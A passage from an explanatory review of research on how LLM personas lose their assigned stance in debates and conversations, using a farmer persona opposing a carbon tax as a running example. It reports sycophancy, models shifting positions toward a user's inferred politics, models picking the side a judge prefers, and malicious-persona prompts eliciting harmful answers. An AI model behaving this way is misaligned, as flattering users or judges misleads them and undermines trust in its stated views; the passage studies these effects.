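When two different models debated from assigned sides, their stances did not all shift in the same way. Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to move towards neutral in both roles, and some GPT opposers even became supportive, contrary to their prompt. Grok's supporters stayed strongly supportive throughout. Grok also takes this side without instructions, which should make the stance easier to keep. However, Grok's opposers still held a different stance from its supporters, which would be surprising if the model's default strongly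 influenced both roles.

The conversations became friendlier as they went on. A judge model scored how far each reply agreed with the one before, from −1 to 1, and the average rose from 0.28 in the first few turns to 0.69 in the last few. In one debate about school uniforms, GPT-4o mini and Gemini ended up thanking and praising each other and barely mentioning uniforms.

### How far one model pulls another

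To measure how much the models influenced each other, Ko and Geiping compared texts rather than ratings. They turned each agent's last reply into an embedding vector and subtracted the average vector for the topic, so that the subject of the debate would not dominate the comparison. Let $s_A$ be where model A ends when it debates itself, $s_B$ where model B ends when it debates itself, and $m_{A|B}$ where A ends when it debates B. The pull on A is then:

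$$\alpha_{A|B} = \frac{(m_{A|B} - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A\rVert^2}$$

The formula measures how far A has moved along the line from its usual endpoint to B's, as a fraction of the line's length. A pull of 0 means A has not moved in B's direction, and 1 means A has drawn level with B's usual endpoint. In two dimensions, suppose A usually ends at (0, 0) and B at (10, 0). If A ends at (3, 8) when it debates B, the pull is 0.3. The pull does not include A's sideways movement of 8 units.

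Claude Haiku had the lowest average pull, 0.266, and GPT-4.1 nano the highest, 0.665. Their 95% intervals (0.235–0.298 and 0.586–0.742) are far apart, but the comparison is uneven because Haiku debated five other models and nano debated only GPT-4o mini, which is from the same developer. In those debates, GPT-4o mini moved about 0.30 of the way towards nano. Nano's pull may be high because it is easy to influence or because it closely resembles GPT-4o mini.

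Neither number measures opinions. Haiku's partners most clearly picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. In a debate about phones in schools, Haiku asked whether the two agents had tested their agreement or were just reinforcing it, and Gemini began to make similar remarks. Grok's supporting and opposing agents came to write similar texts, but their stances stayed apart. A model with a low pull could therefore keep Tom's blunt manner and still have him accept the tax.

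The sideways movement was also large, averaging 0.82 of the distance between the two endpoints. Most of it was probably unrelated to the partner, because Ko and Geiping got 0.75 when they used the model's debates with itself on other topics instead.

The same formula would measure the pull on a persona's opinion if a researcher put stance scores into it. Suppose Tom ends with a score of 2 when Model A plays both speakers, 5 when Model B plays both, and 3 when Model A plays Tom and Model B plays his neighbour. The pull on Model A's Tom is then (3 − 2)/(5 − 2), or one third.

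### How much people converge

Some change in position is normal, since people also change their minds when they talk. For *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected human conversations to compare with simulated ones. They recruited people in the United States, put them in groups of four and gave each group one of 107 controversial statements. After the researchers removed incomplete and off-topic sessions, 2,788 people in 697 groups remained. Each person privately rated their agreement with the statement from 1 to 6 and explained their rating. In each of three rounds, they wrote a short public post and chatted with a different member of the group. Afterwards, they privately rated the statement again.

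Chuang and colleagues built a persona for each participant by putting the person's demographics, first rating, explanation and first post in the prompt. These personas are closer to Tom than the roles in the other debates are, and each has an assigned stance copied from a real person. The models then held the whole discussion by themselves.

Chuang and colleagues measured convergence as the change in the standard deviation of opinions within each group. A negative value means that the members' opinions ended closer together.

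| Group members | Public posts | Private ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.18 | −0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on human conversations | −0.11 | −0.06 |

The Llama groups converged more than three times as much as the human groups in private and about twice as much in public. Fine-tuning on what people had written removed most of the difference in public posts. In private, the fine-tuned groups converged slightly less than people did. Qwen3.5-4B and Mistral 7B showed the same pattern. All three models are small, so the difference from people may be smaller with stronger models.

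Individual personas sometimes moved very far. One participant firmly rejected the claim that mainstream news organisations do a good job, and was still complaining about their bias in the last round. On the original Llama model, this participant's persona announced "a change of heart" and ended at 6, complete agreement, while on the fine-tuned model it stayed at 1.

### Asking the same question again

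A persona's answer can change after a debate simply because the question was asked again. In *PICON*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) tested this with facts rather than opinions. They asked each persona ten questions on topics such as its year of birth, work and children, then 40 questions that built on its earlier answers, and then the first ten again. They did this with eight groups of ten personas and with 63 people.

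Repeating an answer should be easy when the first one is still in the conversation, and most groups did about as well as the people or better. The people scored slightly below 100%, partly because some replied that they had already answered. Three groups did clearly worse. In one case, a persona's year of birth changed from 1999 to 1944.

Kim and colleagues also repeated the questions in a new conversation, where the persona could not see its earlier answers. In the five groups that relied on prompts or retrieved text and ran on Gemini 3 Flash, 79–92% of the answers matched on average. Agreement was 55% for personas from the commercial service Character.ai, and 59% and 31% for two groups that ran on fine-tuned models. Removing the randomness from the output and shuffling the questions raised agreement by one to five points in the five Gemini groups but lowered it in the two fine-tuned ones.

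These results can't show whether a persona is equally consistent on different models, because the five comparable groups shared one model and the others differed in method as well as model. Kim and colleagues also deliberately left out values and preferences, since real people hold attitudes that seem to conflict. But the results suggest comparing any change after a debate with the variation between fresh conversations. If Tom's rating of the tax differs by half a point between two fresh conversations, a half-point change after a debate is weak evidence that his neighbour persuaded him.

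### Three explanations for the movement

Taubenfeld and colleagues think personas return to the model's default stance. The personas might instead accommodate each other, or drift to the middle of the scale whatever the model's default. A single debate between opponents often can't distinguish these explanations, but debates between personas who agree can. In the table, 1 is firmly against the carbon tax, 7 is firmly for it, and the model's default is 6.

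| Speakers and starting positions | Return to the default | Mutual accommodation | Drift to the middle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tom at 2, a supporter at 7 | Tom rises a lot, the supporter falls slightly | Both move towards each other | Both move towards 4 |
| Tom at 2, another opponent at 2 | Both rise towards 6 | Neither moves | Both rise towards 4 |
| Two mild supporters at 5 | Both rise towards 6 | Neither moves | Both fall towards 4 |

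A single equation covers all three. If Tom's stance after turn $t$ is $x_t$ and his neighbour's is $y_t$, then:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + a\,(y_t - x_t) + b\,(d - x_t)$$

The number $a$ is the strength of the neighbour's influence, and $b$ is that of the pull towards a fixed point $d$. With $b = 0$, Tom only accommodates his neighbour. Otherwise, $d$ could be the model's default, the middle of the scale or Tom's own baseline stance, which would keep pulling him back to where he started. Suppose $a = 0.1$, $b = 0.3$ and $d = 6$. If Tom and another opponent both start at 2, Tom moves to 3.2 after one turn, although neither was above 2. Accommodation alone could not cause this move, because it can never take him outside the range of the starting positions.

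In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) fitted this kind of equation to groups of three agents that diagnosed diseases from symptoms. In each of five rounds, an agent saw its own last answer and that of one other agent, then revised its probabilities. They compared three versions of the equation: accommodation only, a pull to the agent's first answer, and a pull to a hidden point estimated from the data. They fitted each version to two runs of a case and used it to predict the changes in a third run.

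For Llama-3.1-70B, the version with a hidden point explained 44% of the variation in the changes, compared with about 5% for each of the others. For Qwen3-32B, it did no better than the others (8% against 10%). For gpt-oss-20b, it predicted worse than assuming the average change. So only Llama-3.1-70B showed a clear pull that neither the other agents nor its own first answer could explain.

Even on Llama, this isn't quite a return to the default stance, because the hidden point usually lay well outside the range of the agents' first answers. The agents had no personas, so those answers were already the model's defaults. Unlike a debate about a tax, the task also had correct diagnoses, though Llama was the least accurate of the three models.

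For the older models that Taubenfeld and colleagues tested, a pull towards the default fits best, and the fine-tuning experiment supports it. In the political debates, accommodation alone can't explain why two Republicans became more moderate with nobody from another party present. A drift to the middle would explain that, but not why Republicans moved much more than Democrats on subjects where the default leaned towards the Democrats, why some GPT opposers crossed the midpoint, or why the critic of the news media went from 1 to 6.

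Accommodation may still account for part of the movement. Chuang and colleagues found that the further a partner's opinion was from a speaker's own, the more the speaker moved toward it, and that the Llama model did this more than people do. But the distance between two opinions depends partly on where the speaker starts. A speaker who starts at 1, the lowest position, can only have partners at the same position or above and can only move up, so some correlation between distance and movement would appear even if partners had no influence. Comparing speakers who start at the same position but meet different partners would avoid this problem.

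Another result from Bandaru and colleagues fits none of the three explanations. On Llama 3.2, two agents from the same party rarely became more extreme when they debated alone. With a neutral agent present, two Republicans became more extreme on illegal immigration, and two Democrats on gun violence and abortion. The partisans had instructions to influence the neutral agent, so its presence may have kept them in role. When two Republicans debated alone, one often dropped its persona and argued the other side.

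The cause of the shift matters when several models share a persona. Suppose Tom starts at 2 on both models, Model A's default is 3, Model B's is 6, and he hears the same scripted arguments on each. If each model's default pulls him toward its own position, his two versions will move apart during the debate. If he accommodates his neighbour or drifts to the middle, both versions will move toward the same point, and any gap between them will come from one model moving faster. The judges in the ADHD study by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues saw one persona's versions move apart over 18 turns, but that study measured traits, and nobody was arguing with the persona.

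## How the position holds under persuasion and user pressure

Tom's neighbour can be another model with a side to defend, but she can also be a person or a simulated user whose messages reach the model in the user's turn. Those messages can trigger sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's stated or apparent views. Post-training probably contributes to it, because people often prefer answers that agree with them, and training on their preferences rewards agreement.

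When a user disagrees with a persona's assigned stance, sycophancy pulls the reply towards the user's view. In the system prompt, Tom opposes the carbon tax, but the latest message comes from someone who supports it. The model can partly satisfy both by having Tom grumble about diesel and then concede that the tax might be fair, which still sounds like a farmer being civil to a neighbour. If one model is more sycophantic than another, the same neighbour will shift Tom's position further on that model, even if he starts from the same position on both.

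### When Tom should change his mind

A persona can change its position and still be following its prompt. Tom is prompted to change his mind only when someone gives him a good reason he had not considered, but he could instead be prompted never to change it. What counts as a failure therefore depends on his prompt and on what his neighbour has said.

| What the neighbour does | Tom, open to a good new reason | Tom, told never to change his view |
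| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeats that the tax is needed | Keeps his position | Keeps his position |
| Mentions that she works for a climate charity | Keeps his position | Keeps his position |
| Shows that a rebate would cover his fuel bill | May soften or change sides | May accept the figures but still opposes the tax |

A listener can also show interest in an argument without accepting it. *A Thousand Faces* (2026), a persuasion benchmark, uses a judge model to sort the listener's position into one of seven labels. There are separate labels for accepting the claim, promising to accept it if a condition is met, being willing to reconsider, and asking for an explanation. Of these, only accepting the claim counts as successful persuasion. A bare "okay" does not count, and neither would "Show me the figures and I'll think about it".

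With the open version of the prompt, models can differ in what they treat as a good reason. If only Model A treats the rebate as one, Tom will end up with different positions on the two models even though both followed the prompt. With the fixed version, any softening of his position is a failure, which makes the models easier to compare but Tom less like a real person.

### The user's identity and the user's opinion

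Fu and colleagues measured two kinds of user pressure separately. They started with 450 political dilemmas about the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy. For each one, GPT-4.1 wrote a short news item with evidence for both sides. In one item, a city raises its minimum wage, low-paid workers earn 20% more an hour, and 12% of small businesses move away.

Thirteen models then commented on the news items. In some conditions, the system prompt described the user as one of nine political types identified by the Pew Research Center, such as "Progressive Left" or "Faith and Flag Conservatives". In others, the user gave an opinion in the first person, or the model received both. Scores ran from −10 (left) to +10 (right), and the shift was the difference from the model's score when it received neither the description nor the opinion.

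Neither kind of pressure gave the model much reason to change its position. A description of the user contains no argument, and the opinions given without an identity were limited to the evidence in the news item. These models had no instruction about when to change their position, but Tom would be breaking his prompt if he changed his in this way.

All 13 models moved towards the politics they inferred from the user's identity. Most also moved towards a stated opinion, but the models that responded most to one kind of pressure tended to respond least to the other (a rank correlation of −0.76). On Llama-3.3-70B, changing the user's identity from left to right moved the score by 4.6 points, and changing the stated opinion moved it by 10.3. On Kimi-K2.5, identity moved the score by 15.8 points, and a stated opinion moved it 5.2 points away from that opinion. A researcher who tested only stated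 opinions would consider Kimi hard to sway. If personas behave similarly, introducing Tom's neighbour as a climate campaigner could shift his position when he runs on Kimi, before she has argued for anything.

Identity and opinion together moved the models by 3.8 to 7.1 points on average, less than the sum of their separate effects (6.6 to 10.5). The limits of the scale may explain part of this difference, since a model that one signal has already moved close to +10 can't move much further.

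When a user's opinion conflicted with their stated political identity, some models followed the identity. A left-leaning opinion from a user described as a "Committed Conservative" moved Kimi 6.9 points to the right and GPT-OSS-120B 6.8 points. However, some of these opinions may not have conflicted with the identity. GPT-4.1 wrote them in the voice of each political type, and one of the paper's examples, a right-leaning opinion from an "Outsider Left" user, ends by saying that paid leave should be a right.

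### Why a persona can set the starting point without adding resistance

Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with five of the models playing political personas themselves. They used three Pew types, one each from the left, centre and right. The table shows how much of the variation in the models' stances came from each source.

| Source of variation | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B | o4-mini | Mistral Small 3.2 |
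| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model's persona | 24.9% | 21.2% | 20.7% | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| User's identity | 6.4% | 4.2% | 13.1% | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| User's opinion | 5.7% | 6.0% | 4.5% | 6.9% | 6.6% |
| Interaction of persona and identity | 0.7% | 1.9% | 2.2% | 4.2% | 1.1% |
| Interaction of persona and opinion | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Most of the rest (58–66%) came from differences between the news items. On three of the models, the persona affected the stance more than anything about the user did. But in Fu and colleagues' analysis of how far users shifted the stance, role-play explained at most 1.3% of the variance. For two groups of equal size, this corresponds to a difference of about 0.23 standard deviations.

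The two results are compatible if the persona and the user each add a fixed amount to the stance. Let $d$ be the model's default stance, $p$ the effect of the persona and $u$ the effect of the user. The stance with the user present is

$$x = d + p + u$$

and without the user it is $d + p$. Subtracting one from the other leaves $u$, so the persona has no effect on how far the user moves the model. A persona that added resistance would shrink the user's effect by some fraction $r$:

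$$x = d + p + (1 - r)\,u$$

Suppose a model's default position on the carbon tax is 5 on the seven-point scale, Tom's persona lowers it by 3, and a user who supports the tax raises it by 1. The user then moves the model from 5 to 6 without the persona and from 2 to 3 with it. The persona has clearly worked, since Tom still sounds like an opponent, but he has moved as far as the model did without it. If the persona also halved the user's effect, he would move only to 2.5.

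This is plausible because of what persona prompts usually contain. A line that says Tom opposes the tax gives his position, but not how he reacts to people who disagree. The description of "Faith and Flag Conservatives" mentions that 53% of them are sceptical of political compromise, but this is a statistic about a group, not an instruction to hold firm. Fu and colleagues did not test an instruction like the one in Tom's prompt, so a persona may still be able to add resistance.

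Their measure could also miss resistance that works in only one direction. A conservative persona might resist left-leaning users but give way more easily to right-leaning ones, which would leave the average size of the shift unchanged. The small interactions in the table make a large effect of this kind unlikely on most of the models. But on o4-mini, the interaction of persona and identity was more than a third as large as the effect of the persona.

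Each result comes from a single response generated at the lowest available temperature. Fu and colleagues expect longer conversations to produce stronger sycophancy, because a model can yield gradually. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), in which researchers summarize their own experiments, reports that a model's beliefs can drift as a conversation gets longer, even without prompts designed to change them. Neither source shows whether a persona that yields as much as the plain assistant in one reply would also do so over ten replies.

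### Choosing a side to please the judge

A model may also give up its default stance because it expects another position to be more persuasive. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested this with o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They asked the models 300 questions that have no single correct answer, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They kept the 145 questions on which every model's answer stayed the same when the question was reworded, and treated those answers as the models' default stances.

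Each model then chose which side to defend to try to convince a judge. In one condition, the prompt described a judge who would probably disagree with the model's default position. For instance, a model that had put duty above retribution faced a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice. All four models abandoned their default position far more often with such a judge than when the prompt didn't describe the judge.

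This doesn't mean the models had changed their minds, since nobody had given them an argument and choosing the side the judge already prefers is a sensible way to win. But the result suggests the goal in a persona prompt matters. If the prompt tells Tom to win his neighbour over, the model may give him a position she already likes, which it might not do if the prompt only told him to say what he thinks. The study can't show whether the models would have kept their chosen side under pressure, because the debate instructions forbade them to concede.

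Carro and colleagues also had each model argue both sides. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was more likely to side with a model that was defending its default position. Yet when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments, it rated those against the model's default position as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more. Carro and colleagues note that people who lie often give longer and more elaborate accounts, but are unsure whether this applies to models.

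The judge's own opinions may explain the conflict. When the same question came up repeatedly, the judge, Haiku, chose the same side about 78–86% of the time, regardless of who defended it. If Haiku shares many of the debaters' default positions, the default side would win more often even with weaker arguments.

Both results are a warning to researchers who use Tom to compare how well models argue. Tom's opposition to the tax may match Model A's default position and contradict Model B's. He could then argue differently on the two models, or get different scores from the judge, even if he holds the same position on both.

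### Whether a changed position lasts

A persona that changes its position under pressure may return to it once the conversation changes topic. In *Persuasion Propagation*, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) had three small models choose between opposing claims on questions such as whether professors should keep tenure in its present form. The models chose again after seeing an argument for the claim they had not chosen, and a third time after eight unrelated questions and answers. The table compares arguments that appealed to authority, one of five tactics, with a control that used no tactic.

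| Model | Message | Changed and stayed changed | Changed, then reverted | Never changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-4.1-nano | Control | 51.5% | 28.6% | 19.9% |
| gpt-4.1-nano | Authority | 69.4% | 20.9% | 9.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | Control | 32.7% | 5.6% | 61.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | Authority | 43.9% | 6.6% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Control | 86.7% | 0.5% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Authority | 75.0% | 0.5% | 24.5% |

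With appeals to authority, gpt-4.1-nano changed its answer in 90% of trials, but nearly a quarter of those changes disappeared after the unrelated questions. A researcher who measured Tom's position only straight after his neighbour's best argument could therefore overestimate how much she had persuaded him. On Llama, almost no changes disappeared.

Lasting changes alone are not enough to establish persuasion. Llama changed its answer in 87% of control trials, more often than with any of the tactics, so most of its changes can't have come from the quality of the arguments. On the other two models, appeals to authority increased lasting changes by 18 and 11 percentage points over the control. These differences estimate the tactic's effect better than the totals do.

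Jeong and colleagues also gave the models short personas that described a manner of speaking but no opinions. With the control message, a persona described as neutral, concise and practical had the lowest rate of lasting change on Mistral (14.3%) and the highest on Llama (92.9%). The persona's effect seems to depend on the model, though the percentages are all multiples of 1/28, so each probably comes from very few trials. If the effect is real, Tom's bluntness could make him more stubborn on one model and easier to sway on another.

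### One persuader or two

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* followed persuasion over ten rounds in networks of 18 to 42 agents. It used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with one model playing every agent in a network, and covered 4,400 runs. After each round, the listeners answered a seven-option question about a policy. The belief score weights each option by the probability the model gave it:

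$$b = \sum_{k=1}^{7} p_k\,\frac{k-1}{6}$$

If a listener gives options 2 and 3 a probability of 50% each, its score is 0.5 × 1/6 + 0.5 × 2/6 = 0.25. The score can therefore change slightly even when the listener's most likely answer stays the same.

The listeners' average beliefs generally moved away from the model's default and towards the persuader's position when there was one persuader, but ended much closer to the default when two persuaders took opposite sides. Although their starting beliefs didn't depend on the topic, listeners on all four models finished higher on climate and economic policy and lower on cultural and social norms.

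This is consistent with a pull towards the model's default stance that shows when the arguments on the two sides roughly cancel out. But the persuaders ran on the same model as the listeners, and may have argued better for the side the model favours. Under either explanation, hearing both sides would not necessarily keep Tom near his assigned stance.

The experiment can't show how well a fixed persona resists persuasion, because the listeners' personas weren't fixed. The program rewrote each listener's prompt to match its latest belief score, using the ladder of stance sentences. When a listener moved from "somewhat disagree" to "no strong opinion", its new prompt described it as neutral, so nothing in the prompt held it to its original position. The listeners were also allowed to update their beliefs, so much of the movement may have been warranted.

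Listeners rarely said when they had changed their position. Only 0.18% of their messages explicitly reversed an earlier view, and 12.4% softened one. A judge who counts only explicit reversals would therefore miss many of Tom's changes.

### New arguments and new wording

In *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated people respond to an argument's content or just its wording. They collected 1,821 Reddit conversations in which a user had discussed Claude, DeepSeek or Llama. A simulator model read each conversation and predicted whether the user would end up positive (1), neutral (0) or negative (−1) about the product. Another model then rewrote the last message from someone other than the user, and the simulator predicted again. The user was represented by the messages they had already written, with no persona prompt.

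When the rewrite was just a paraphrase, the average prediction moved by at most 0.024 for any topic and simulator. New arguments in the product's favour usually moved it much further.

| Product discussed | GPT-5.2: start | GPT-5.2: change | Claude Sonnet 4.6: start | Claude Sonnet 4.6: change | Qwen3.5-Plus: start | Qwen3.5-Plus: change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 0.234 | +0.113 | 0.339 | +0.079 | 0.186 | +0.302 |
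| DeepSeek | 0.170 | +0.029 | 0.249 | +0.037 | 0.154 | +0.092 |
| Llama | 0.133 | +0.125 | 0.269 | +0.167 | 0.163 | +0.252 |

Zhang and colleagues mostly report these changes as percentages of the starting average, which makes them look very large. Qwen's change on Claude is 162% by that measure, but only 15% of the length of the scale. Still, the simulators differ considerably. The people discussing Claude were more positive on Sonnet than on Qwen before the new arguments, but more positive on Qwen afterwards.

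Some of this movement may be warranted, because the simulated users had heard arguments that were not in the original conversation. But replacing the message with a meme moved GPT-5.2's predictions about as much as the new arguments did (0.088 on average, compared with 0.080). A meme's short caption is rarely a good reason to change one's mind, so a simulated user can apparently move about as far without a good reason. Zhang and colleagues make no claim about whether real users would have moved as far.

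The simulator's instructions encouraged both kinds of movement. It had to consider how the arguments, tone and interactions might influence the user, and to answer "neutral" if there was too little evidence of a change. A firm critic who had heard nothing persuasive could therefore become neutral by default. A prompt for Tom should instead make his assigned stance the fallback.

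## Why the position slips and what keeps it in place

Tom's assigned stance appears once, at the top of the conversation. By the tenth turn, the model's input also contains about twenty later messages, and half of them may contain arguments against it. Sycophancy is one reason his position might slip, and researchers have proposed several others. To show that a factor causes the slip, they have to change only that factor and see whether the persona changes. Some of the experiments below do this, but they measured style, traits or identity rather than a persona's opinion on a stated proposition, so applying their results to Tom's view of the tax is an inference.

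### Fading influence of the system prompt

When a model writes a word, it gives each earlier word in the conversation a weight, called attention. The weights add up to 1, so a longer conversation can leave less for the persona prompt. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, investigated whether this is why chatbots stop following their system prompts. They wrote 100 prompts, such as "Always reply in French", each with a test question and a short program to score the answer. Two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B with different prompts then talked for eight rounds. To measure drift at a given round, they gave one copy its test question in place of the other copy's message.

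Over the eight rounds, the tested copy followed its own prompt less and less and began to follow the other copy's. Its adherence also fell when the other copy had no system prompt, so the drift didn't require a competing instruction. GPT-3.5 also drifted.

Let $\alpha_{t,i}$ be the attention that the model gives to word $i$ when it writes word $t$. If the system prompt is $n$ words long, its share of the attention is:

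$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{t,i}$$

This share of attention stayed almost constant within a reply but dropped sharply from one reply to the next. Li and colleagues say this shows only that fading attention and drift occur together. Even the evidence for that link is limited, because the published attention curves come from a single component of the much smaller LLaMA2-7B.

Their remedy, split-softmax, is a better test because it changes the attention directly. It raises the prompt's share from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1, and shrinks the other weights so that the total stays at 1. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The model then followed its prompt better, but its score on a general knowledge test fell, and stronger settings lowered it further. So attention to the prompt affects how well a model follows it. This doesn't prove that fading attention caused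 the original drift, since extra attention could help even if the drift had another cause.

Later work suggests that conversation length alone doesn't explain drift. *ContextEcho* compared models' answers after a real coding session with those after meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure. For 17 of the 23 models, answers after the real session were less like the usual assistant's, by at least 0.30 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The effect often appeared at the earliest point measured and didn't grow steadily afterwards. Shuffled or unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so it didn't depend on one particular history.

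This is causal evidence that the content of a conversation matters. It doesn't rule out a role for attention, because real text may draw more attention than filler. But the manner that slipped in these sessions came from training, not from a persona prompt, so declining attention to a prompt can't be the whole explanation.

### The pull of the trained assistant

Post-training teaches a model to play a particular character, a helpful assistant. If Tom's persona weakens, the model may revert to this character, which is more polite than Tom and may hold a different opinion on the tax.

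Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character in the activations of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Activations are the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. Each model played 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and answered 240 questions in each role under five different prompts. A judge model removed answers that didn't express the role. The researchers averaged the activations for each role and did the same for answers the model gave as itself. If $\bar{h}_{\text{assistant}}$ is the average for the model as itself and $\bar{h}_r$ is the average for role $r$, the assistant axis is:

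$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar{h}_r$$

where $R$ is the number of role averages, counting only answers that fully took on the role. A reply's position on the axis shows how close the model is to its usual assistant character. The axis also closely matched the direction in which the roles differed most from one another, although the researchers had found that direction without singling out the assistant.

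Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis affects behaviour by shifting the models' activations along it while they were answering. They used 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and economist, which the models normally played while still calling themselves AI. Shifting the activations away from the assistant made the models take on other identities more often. For example, when Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, its answer changed from Alibaba to São Paulo, as a place of birth. Larger shifts made some models' answers mystical and theatrical. Shifts towards the assistant reduced harmful answers to prompts that assign a malicious persona. These results are causal evidence that the axis influences how fully a model takes on a role.

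The evidence on what moves a model along the axis in ordinary conversation is mostly correlational. In conversations with simulated users, the models stayed near the assistant end when the subject was coding or writing, but moved away from it when the subject was emotional problems or the nature of AI. The user's latest message predicted 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. The persona therefore doesn't seem to fade steadily with every turn. However, the users' messages depended on the earlier conversation.

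These models had no persona prompt, so they drifted away from the assistant, whereas Tom would drift towards it. One conversation shows movement towards the assistant. Qwen began as an information broker who dealt in insider trading, far from the assistant end. Questions about its background moved it further away, and requests for explanations brought it back. After enough explanations, Qwen refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns, although it had consistently answered earlier unethical requests. Tom's neighbour might have a similar effect if she asked him to explain how a carbon tax works instead of asking about his farm.

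Lu and colleagues then limited how far the model could move from the assistant, a method they call activation capping. At each chosen layer of the model, they changed the activations $h$ as follows:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min\left(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0\right)$$

Here $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the position on the axis, with $v$ scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. If $\tau$ is 5, an activation at 7 stays the same, and one at 3 moves up to 5. On Qwen and Llama, the best setting cut harmful answers to malicious-persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence.

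These tests measured whether models took on a role, gave harmful answers and kept their abilities, not what opinions they expressed. The closest example to a test of opinion is Llama playing an eco-extremist, which recommended vandalism when left alone and boycotts when pushed towards the assistant role. Both answers opposed the same businesses, but the judge scored them for harm.

Capping would also be the wrong remedy for Tom, since it keeps a model close to the assistant persona. Reversing the formula would keep the model away from that persona, but the model could then play a ghost or a jester instead of a farmer. The method requires access to a model's activations, which developers of closed models don't usually provide.

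### When the persona leaves the system prompt

In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, began to refer to Paul as someone else. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) traced the problem to the software that ran the agent. The software put the persona in the system prompt when it started a session but left it out when it resumed one. Resumed sessions still included the conversation history, with everything the agent had said as Paul.

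Fraile Navarro then recreated the fault on the same model. The software included the persona in the system prompt either with every message or only with the first. Before a test message from a human, the agent received between 1 and 15 automated checks for anything to do. None of the 20 sessions failed when the persona was sent with every message, but 37 of 40 failed when it was sent only with the first. In most of these failures, the agent treated Paul as a third party or didn't recognise that the user was writing to it. All ten sessions with a single check failed, and more checks didn't make failure more likely.

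Restoring the persona to the system prompt brought Paul back in all 10 sessions. In another test, the agent switched from speaking about Paul to speaking as him in all five conversations when the persona was restored. This is causal evidence that the persona's place in the system prompt matters, because the earlier conversation remained available throughout.

The conversation history could sometimes sustain the persona after it was removed from the system prompt. None of 20 sessions treated Paul as someone else when the history was a conversation with a human that included many details about him. Fraile Navarro notes that this comparison changed both the kind of speaker and the content, so it can't show which one helped.

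A persona can also disappear without any obvious sign in the conversation. Some agents behaved normally again after the user corrected them. When the user then asked who was speaking, only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 agents whose prompt still contained the persona. These figures use a scoring scheme that Fraile Navarro revised after raters disagreed, but the original scheme gave similar results (0 of 18 and 15 of 17).

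The study covers one model and measures identity, not stance. The software's own system prompt stayed in place, so the identity that replaced Paul may have come partly from that prompt and not only from training. Still, a researcher comparing models could easily mistake this software fault for a difference between the models. If the software for Model B drops Tom's prompt after the first turn and the software for Model A doesn't, Tom may drift only on Model B.

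### Model size and family

Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, asked which models drift most. Two copies of the same model discussed 36 personal themes, such as friendship and regret. After every 12 themes, the models filled in 14 questionnaires on personality, relationships, motivation and emotion, which gave 40 scores in total. The main comparison used no personas. This table shows how many of the 40 scores did not change significantly during the conversation.

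| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 23 (8B) | 6 (70B) | 7 (405B) |
| Mixtral | 27 (8x7B) | 19 (8x22B) | – |
| Qwen 2 | 20 (7B) | 16 (72B) | – |

Seven scores stayed stable with GPT-3.5 Turbo and five with GPT-4o. Choi and colleagues conclude that larger models drift more and that size matters more than model family. The second conclusion looks doubtful because, among the medium models, 6 scores stayed stable with LLaMA and 16 with Qwen, a larger difference than the difference between the two sizes of Qwen or Mixtral.

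The researchers suggest that larger models invent details about their lives, which then influence their later answers. Small models more often replied that they were an AI, so they had less of a character to lose. The researchers based this explanation on reading the conversations and comparing their topics. They didn't test it by preventing the larger models from inventing details. The models also differed in training, not just size. Both results are therefore correlational. Counting non-significant changes can also make a model with noisy answers look stable. All nine models are now old. In *ContextEcho*'s more recent comparison, neither model family nor reasoning tier predicted drift well.

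Choi and colleagues tried personas only on GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.1 405B, using one set of emotionally sensitive personas and another of outgoing, goal-oriented ones. The personas made LLaMA more stable but hardly helped GPT-4o. GPT-4o kept 2 scores stable with one set and 6 with the other, compared with 5 without a persona. LLaMA kept 16 and 10, compared with 7, though the paper's text and table disagree about which set produced which LLaMA result.

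### Repeating the persona

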